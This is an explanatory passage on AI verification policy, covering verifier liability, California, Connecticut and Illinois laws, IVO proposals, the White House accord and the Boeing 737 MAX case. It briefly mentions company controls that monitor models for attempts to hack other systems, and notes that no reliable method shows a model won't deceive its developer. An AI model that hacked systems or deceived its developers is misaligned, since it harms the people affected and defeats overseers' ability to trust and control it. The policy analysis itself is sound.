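The deployer is often the easiest party to sue, because the customer dealt with it directly. When Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a tribunal rejected the argument. Professionals usually can't shift responsibility to their tools either. *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* (Steele, 2026) reports that Connecticut's judges now require anyone who files AI-produced citations or evidence to verify them independently, and can end the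 case of anyone who doesn't.

Revised EU rules treat software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim compensation from the developer without proving that it was careless. The rules also cover damaged property but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a client whose only loss was the fee for a bad report.

### Limits on what a verifier pays

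Verifiers usually limit their liability by contract, often to the fee or a small multiple of it. For example, a verifier might charge $10,000 for a check and limit its liability to $20,000. Suppose another $3,000 of testing would lower the chance of a $1 million loss by one percentage point. The extra testing is worth $10,000 to the client, but it reduces the verifier's expected payment by only $200. A verifier that cares only about money won't do the extra testing unless the client pays for it.

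Such a limit binds the client that signed the contract but doesn't automatically bind other people who rely on the certificate. Many verifiers therefore state who may rely on their report. Courts have also been reluctant to let every reader sue. In 1931 New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved false accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender that relied on those accounts, although they could still be liable for fraud.

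Certifiers of consumer products can find it harder to limit their liability. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. She had no contract with the magazine, but the seal encouraged people to buy the shoes. Such claims remain uncertain, as the long litigation over PIP's breast implants shows. Laws also restrict which liabilities a contract can exclude. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business can't exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence.

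### Opinions and warranties

Most verifiers give an opinion, such as "in our view this system meets the standard". If the opinion is wrong, a client who wants damages generally has to prove that the verifier was careless. A warranty is a promise that something is true. If a verifier warrants that every work in a reference list exists, and one doesn't, the verifier has broken its promise however carefully it checked.

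A warranty can reward careful verifiers in a way that an opinion can't. In the example above, suppose the chance of the $1 million loss is 2% after the ordinary check and 1% after the extra testing. A verifier that warrants the result for $500,000 then expects to pay out $10,000 after the ordinary check and $5,000 after the extra testing. Since the extra testing costs $3,000, the careful verifier's expected costs are $2,000 lower than the careless one's. It can therefore charge less, whereas in a market for opinions careless verifiers can undercut careful ones.

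A verifier's warranty is only useful if the verifier can pay claims on it. A small testing firm with $200,000 in the bank can't honour a $500,000 warranty without insurance, and many professional liability policies exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care. Armilla addressed this in 2023 by selling performance warranties backed by larger insurers, including Swiss Re. A warranty also has to cover something measurable. A verifier can warrant that a report's references are real or that a chatbot scores at least 95% on an agreed test, but hardly anyone could safely warrant that a report's advice is good.

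### California's retreat from immunity

Governments can also create demand for certificates by protecting certified companies from lawsuits. In March 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed letting defendants defeat claims for injury or property damage by showing that the AI system was certified by a state-designated private body when the harm occurred. The defense would have applied to all such claims except those alleging intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised companies to consider how it could affect their legal strategy.

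The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticised the shield using the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer. The shield also gave companies that used certified AI a reason not to look for problems, because knowledge of a danger might help to prove intent.

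The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption would not cover deployers, whom the shield would have protected. The change greatly weakened the bill's protection. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that contrary evidence can overcome may change few results.

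Later drafts dropped the presumption too, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under its text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can use the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it was too narrow or out of date. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria, so courts may not see such an audit for some time.

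### Connecticut's narrower rule

Connecticut also first considered a stronger measure, a "safe harbor" program that would have given companies following approved guidelines some protection from the state's data privacy and unfair trade laws and a chance to correct violations (Connecticut General Assembly, early bill summary, 2026). An amendment removed this program and added a pilot scheme for independent verification (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis*, 2026).

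Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030. A court can consider a model's verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the verification covered that specific harm. A certificate for data security would therefore not help a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. A developer also can't use verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

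Developers lose the benefit if they acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The last condition gives the verifier some power after it gives its approval. Because the benefit covers only injury and property damage, a developer can't rely on verification when a business sues it over a purely financial loss, which may be the most common kind of loss from AI-written reports.

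### Whether protection creates demand or rewards weak certificates

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $1 million a year. A strict audit, including repairs, costs $600,000 a year and would halve the risk. Without legal protection, the audit would save the developer only $500,000 in expected legal costs, so it wouldn't buy the audit for that reason alone. With full immunity for certified systems, the audit would save it $1 million, so it would buy it. This is the best argument for protection, especially since the audit would also prevent harm to people outside the company.

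A developer may otherwise have a reason to avoid audits, because a report that lists ten faults can become evidence against a company that repairs only nine. Supporters of SB 813 also argued that expert bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could amend a law.

But immunity is worth the same $1 million whether the certifier is strict or lenient. If a lenient certifier charges $100,000 and requires no repairs, the developer gains $900,000 from its certificate, compared with $400,000 from the strict one. The developer will choose the lenient certifier, and the risk to the public will remain at 1%. The Judiciary Committee's staff expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for clients, and noted that the only penalty a certifier faced under the bill was losing its designation. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

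The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. California adopted a similar rule. It makes a strict audit more valuable than a weak one if a judge or jury can tell them apart, which will often require expert witnesses. Developers also can't be sure in advance how much weight a court will give an audit. The rule will therefore probably create less demand for audits than immunity would have.

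Immunity would also have weakened the insurer's reason to check. An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability pays nothing if certification defeats the claim, even if the certification was mistaken, and the injured person bears the loss. A state that wants insurers to demand good verification has to leave certified companies liable for at least part of the harm they cause.

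## Deciding what the law should require

An employer that buys software to rank job applicants can ask the vendor for an audit, but the applicants can't. The employer has little reason to pay for a strict check, because it may never notice if the software wrongly rejects good candidates, and most of the loss falls on people who had no part in the purchase. Similarly, criminals might use an AI model to attack a hospital that has never done business with the model's developer, and that hospital couldn't have asked for an audit either.

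The usual argument for making checks compulsory is that AI errors can harm people other than the buyer. Buyers can also demand too little checking even when they bear all the harm themselves, if they don't understand what a certificate means.

### Buyers who can't read the certificate

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two companies sell AI services and every user buys from one of them. Each company first decides whether to offer an ordinary AI model or a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. A company with the reliable model can then buy a certificate, after which both companies set their prices.

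The certificate is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The others choose by price, speed and familiarity, though they still get fewer errors if they happen to buy the reliable service.

Suppose reliability is worth $30 to each user, the reliable model's slower answers cost each user $3 in lost time, and the model costs $7 more per user to run. Providing it then creates a net gain of $20 per user. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of $6, which is $9 (30% of $30) minus $3. That is less than the extra $7, so neither company offers the reliable model, even if developing it is free.

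If 60% of users understand the certificate, the average advantage they see rises to $15, and a company can profit from reliability, but the profit may still be too small to justify developing the model. Suppose the users most attached to one company would put up with $20 of inconvenience before switching to the other. The first company to offer the reliable model then earns about $2.80 more per user in the market, before development costs, while the companies and users together gain about $11. If development costs $5 per user, neither company builds the model, even though the total gain would exceed the cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

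Clearer certificates help by increasing the share of users who understand them, but liability works even if that share stays at 30%. If the ordinary model does $10 more harm per user and its maker has to pay for half of that, the reliable model's extra cost falls from $7 to $2, and the $6 advantage that users see is enough to cover it. A law could also ban the ordinary model, but in this example a ban is worthwhile only if development costs each company less than $10 per user. For users who value reliability at $8, a ban does more harm than good even if development is free, so Zhang and colleagues recommend setting minimum standards separately for each use.

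The model assumes certificates are truthful, so it leaves out lenient verifiers and makes certification look more effective than it may be. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, which makes the case for legal rules look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining liability with some legal protection for certified companies, but don't test that combination in the model. Such protection can also reward weak certificates, as the previous section explained.

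### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory system in which the government doesn't have to write the technical rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they describe roughly these steps:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators. Each has to show that its methods can achieve those results.
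3. The government requires companies in the industry to buy regulation from a licensed organisation, but each company can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them. It can invent new methods, such as software that monitors a system continuously.
5. The government measures the results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

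The licence is supposed to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. Suppose the government allows two serious accidents per million miles. One regulator charges $3 million a year, and its clients average 1.5 accidents. Another charges $1 million, and its clients average six. Companies would prefer the cheaper regulator, but it would lose its licence. If a third regulator could keep its clients' average to 1.5 accidents while charging $2 million, it could win clients from the first without making the public less safe.

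This works only if the government can measure the results, which is difficult for rare disasters. If a lenient regulator has ten clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there is a 37% chance that none of them causes one in ten years, and the government would then have no bad results to act on. To find the lenient regulator before a disaster, the government would have to inspect the regulator's work, for example by repeating some of its tests.

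How the government pays private regulators also matters. Using a game-theory model, Paolo Bova and colleagues warn in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies adapt to how hard regulators look, so a regulator that looks harder may catch less and earn less. This resembles the verifier's dilemma in bounty markets. They recommend paying all regulators except those that miss something they should have caught.

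### How the IVO proposals differ

Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, promotes a version that is voluntary for AI companies. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government again sets the outcomes and licenses private experts, here called IVOs, to write technical criteria and check AI models against them. Companies whose models pass get a seal of approval, and a state could add some protection from lawsuits.

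In Fathom's system, an IVO would withdraw its certificate from a model that no longer met the standard, but the developer could keep selling the model. In a regulatory market, by contrast, a company that left one private regulator would have to find another. A strict IVO can therefore lose clients who switch to a more lenient IVO or decide they don't need a certificate.

Fathom argues that the seal would make safety a commercial advantage. It also wants states to recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences. That would spare developers from repeating the same check in fifty states, but it would also let them get verified in the state with the most lenient IVOs.

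Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which AI uses need an independent verification organization (IVO), based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether existing regulators can already check the system. A model might not need an IVO for drafting emails but might need one when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. An IVO's findings would apply only to the version and use it examined. Kalkar and colleagues would also make companies pay into a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own verifier.

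### What California, Connecticut and Illinois have enacted

Three American states passed laws on AI verification in 2026. Only Illinois requires anyone to buy an audit.

| | California SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | Companies that volunteer | Developers that volunteer | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, every year from 2028 |
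| Who approves verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection, which can approve up to five | No state body |
| Safeguards on verifiers | Payment can't depend on the result, and the client can't control the verifier | The state approves each verifier and sets the risk standards | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer |
| Main sanction or pressure | An IVO can lose its designation | A developer that misleads its verifier or ignores a required correction loses the benefit in court | The attorney general can read the audit reports |

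California's law mostly sets up a system for choosing verifiers. The text CalMatters reprints gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, so the law keeps the client-pays model. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

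Each IVO will have to report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The law doesn't require it to report how many clients failed verification, so buyers won't be able to tell from these reports which IVOs are lenient.

An earlier draft came closer to a regulatory market. According to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, the draft would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law dropped the commission and the two standards. The agency will instead draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Buyers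 will therefore learn from an IVO's designation that the state considers the verifier competent, but not how safe a system has to be to pass.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to join a state registry by 2029. According to CIO Dive, the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that the two laws were a first step towards requiring more audits. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but supported California's approach.

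Illinois's audit requirement starts with the largest developers. The committee's analysis says auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, and must report their methods, any conflicts of interest and any important way the developer failed to meet the law's requirements. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a high-level summary, and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report.

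However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has written and followed a safety framework, as the law requires. A developer with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one that made specific promises. The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist in any detail for frontier AI. And because no state body approves the auditors, the state can't withdraw approval from a careless one.

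Other states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs that choose for themselves which risks to assess, so two licensed IVOs could check completely different things.

### Bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would make checks compulsory for the largest developers. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer violations to the attorney general. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months, but the Department of Commerce would issue the licences.

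The Great American AI Act would override some state laws and, according to Kalkar and colleagues, protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more firms to become IVOs, since a small testing firm could never pay for a catastrophe. But it would weaken their reason to be careful. For example, if a bad approval could cost an IVO $100 million in damages and $10 million in lost business after losing its licence, immunity would remove about nine-tenths of its potential loss.

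Anthropic has proposed a draft law. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this narrow focus lets developers decide which harms matter and neglects more common ones. A narrow focus has a practical advantage while there are few evaluators, but it would not help the rejected job applicants.

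### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
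- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Because it also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai points out. One could give a hired team six months of access to its unreleased models, while the other could pay a business partner to spend a week reading its policies.

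The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit will help write the criteria. Their engineers know the systems best but also have an interest in criteria that their companies already meet. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord leaves legislation for later, saying only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

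Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

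The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether the companies have kept their promises, but a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would check. Even a basic AAL-1 audit takes weeks to months, so a board committee that meets in January may have little to review beyond a contract and a plan.

### Leniency and capture

Compulsory checks guarantee verifiers some business, but they don't stop clients from looking for the most lenient verifier. Illinois lets each developer choose its auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. Hadfield and Clark propose withdrawing a lenient verifier's licence. But verifiers have to believe this would happen, and a government may hesitate to close one of only a few large verifiers, as the KPMG case of 2005 suggests. Licensing more verifiers would help, as would a power to suspend a verifier from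 one kind of work without closing it.

A verifier can also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. To guard against this, Kalkar and colleagues want their oversight body to review especially important evaluations, those that prompt credible complaints, and a random selection of others. If the body finds an unsupported conclusion, the IVO would have to repeat the work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the IVO would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its designation.

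Companies can also capture the people who choose and oversee IVOs. As supporters of private verification point out, companies can influence an ordinary government regulator too, but an IVO system gives them two bodies to influence, the verifier and the agency that licenses it. The agency is useful mainly if it does some checking of its own.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

When California's legislature considered AB 1405, business groups including the Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and staff. The Assembly committee treated this as a reason to build a system for approving auditors. Both sides have a point. Auditors won't train staff for work that nobody buys, but if a law requires thousands of audits before there are competent auditors, many of those audits will be poor.

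The British government examined the same problem in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025. An earlier government study had counted 524 companies with about 12,500 employees in the UK's AI assurance market, but only 84 of them specialised in it. The roadmap concluded that assurance work needs an unusual mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and that existing training doesn't provide enough of it. It also concluded that assurance firms often can't get the information they need from developers.

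The government decided to start with professionals' qualifications, because the technical standards for certifying AI systems were still immature. It planned to bring together experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on access to information. These could later become the basis for certifying professionals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan should improve the supply of assurance, but it doesn't require any company to hire an assurance professional.

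The number of evaluators a law requires depends on its scope. If ten developers each need two audits a year, and each audit occupies eight specialists for three months, the work requires 40 full-time specialists. If 5,000 companies each need an annual audit of their hiring software, and each audit takes three people one month, the work requires 1,250 full-time evaluators. The 40 specialists would have to be more skilled, but a government could realistically help train that many before the audits begin.

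### Whether the methods are good enough

More evaluators won't help if nobody knows how to do the evaluation. Evaluators can measure how often a chatbot invents references, but they have no comparably reliable way to show that a new model won't deceive its developer. If a law requires a verdict on both, the verdict on deception may be a guess, even though it looks as official as the one on references.

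Kalkar and colleagues would therefore separate requirements that evaluators can already check from those that still lack a reliable method, and add duties as the methods improve. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a permitted result. Otherwise, an IVO without enough information must either fail a system that may be sound or pass one that may not be. An inconclusive result still has to have consequences for the company, because a developer that can keep selling its system after one may prefer to withhold the evidence.

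Forensic laboratories compared bite marks and bullets for decades before outside scientists reviewed how often those methods gave wrong answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar reviews for AI evaluation methods, along with tests in which evaluators don't know which cases are real and which are tests. Both would take time and money, but they could give a legislature the error rates it needs to decide which checks to require.

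### Cost to smaller companies

Illinois avoids most of this problem by excluding developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. An AAL-1 audit costing $600,000 would take about 0.1% of annual revenue at that threshold, but 12% at a company with revenue of $5 million, which might close the company or persuade it to sell itself to a larger rival.

But the depth of the check should depend on the possible harm rather than on revenue, because a start-up with few sales could release a model that helps people make weapons, while a large company may use AI only to sort its email. Companies can also avoid some of the cost. California's law directs the agency to let companies reuse, where practicable, an audit they bought to satisfy a similar requirement. Similarly, a start-up that builds on another company's model could rely on the developer's audit of that model, as long as it covers the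 version the start-up uses, and pay only to check its own instructions and tools.

### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. But the FAA doesn't do all the checking itself. From 2009 it authorised a unit of Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX.

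The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials didn't learn the full extent of the change. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

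A congressional investigation published in 2020 found that oversight had been weak, with an FAA office of about 45 people supervising roughly 1,500 in Boeing's unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

IVOs would be separate companies, so their staff wouldn't work for the developer whose product they check. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although a client could still pressure an IVO by threatening to leave. But even an independent verifier that had approved the original, weaker MCAS would have been wrong about the final version if Boeing hadn't told it about the change. An AI law therefore needs to make developers report important changes to their verifiers, with penalties for concealing them.

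The crashes don't prove that governments should do all the checking themselves. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the checking itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. US airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA relied on delegation. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people who do the delegated work. It also restricted delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA had checked the manufacturer's assumptions.

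The FAA has also shown how to take back part of a delegated power. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors do it. It didn't let Boeing issue any of them again until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks. The FAA could take over the work because it employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft. A state agency that licenses IVOs without employing testers could suspend a bad IVO, but it couldn't do the IVO's work in the meantime.

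### Voluntary, required or public

Governments can choose different systems for different uses of AI. The best choice depends on who would be harmed, whether buyers understand the results and how many competent verifiers exist.

| Approach | Conditions that favor it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary checks | The buyer bears most of the harm and can understand the report | Companies with serious faults can stay away |
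| Checks required by large customers | A government or other large customer buys much of the product and can set clear terms | Companies that don't want the contract escape |
| Compulsory private checks | Outsiders could be harmed, the standard is measurable and there are several competent verifiers | Companies may choose lenient verifiers |
| Direct government checks | A failure could be catastrophic, the evidence is secret or there are too few verifiers to compete | The agency may lack staff, act slowly or face political pressure |

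Voluntary checks are enough for a company that buys an AI-written market report for its own use. It can hire an expert to read the report, and it bears most of the loss if the report is wrong.

A large customer can require a check without a new law. Under FedRAMP, a US programme begun in 2011, cloud computing companies generally need a security authorisation to sell to federal agencies, and accredited private assessors usually do the testing. If such a check costs an AI vendor $300,000 and the contract brings in $2 million of profit, the vendor will pay for it even if its other customers don't understand the result. Those customers also benefit if they use the same version. Government purchasing is a good way to try out a standard before making it compulsory, but a purchasing requirement wouldn't protect job applicants if the vendor sold only to private employers.

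Compulsory private checks suit hiring software better. The harm falls on outsiders, and an auditor can measure some of it, for example by testing whether equally qualified applicants get different scores. A state could start with the largest vendors and extend the rule as more auditors qualify.

The case for direct government checking is stronger for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require secret information, and only a few organisations may be able to do it. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government can examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. If Congress made such checks compulsory, developers could pay for them without choosing the tester. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992 to help fund its review of their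 clinical trials.
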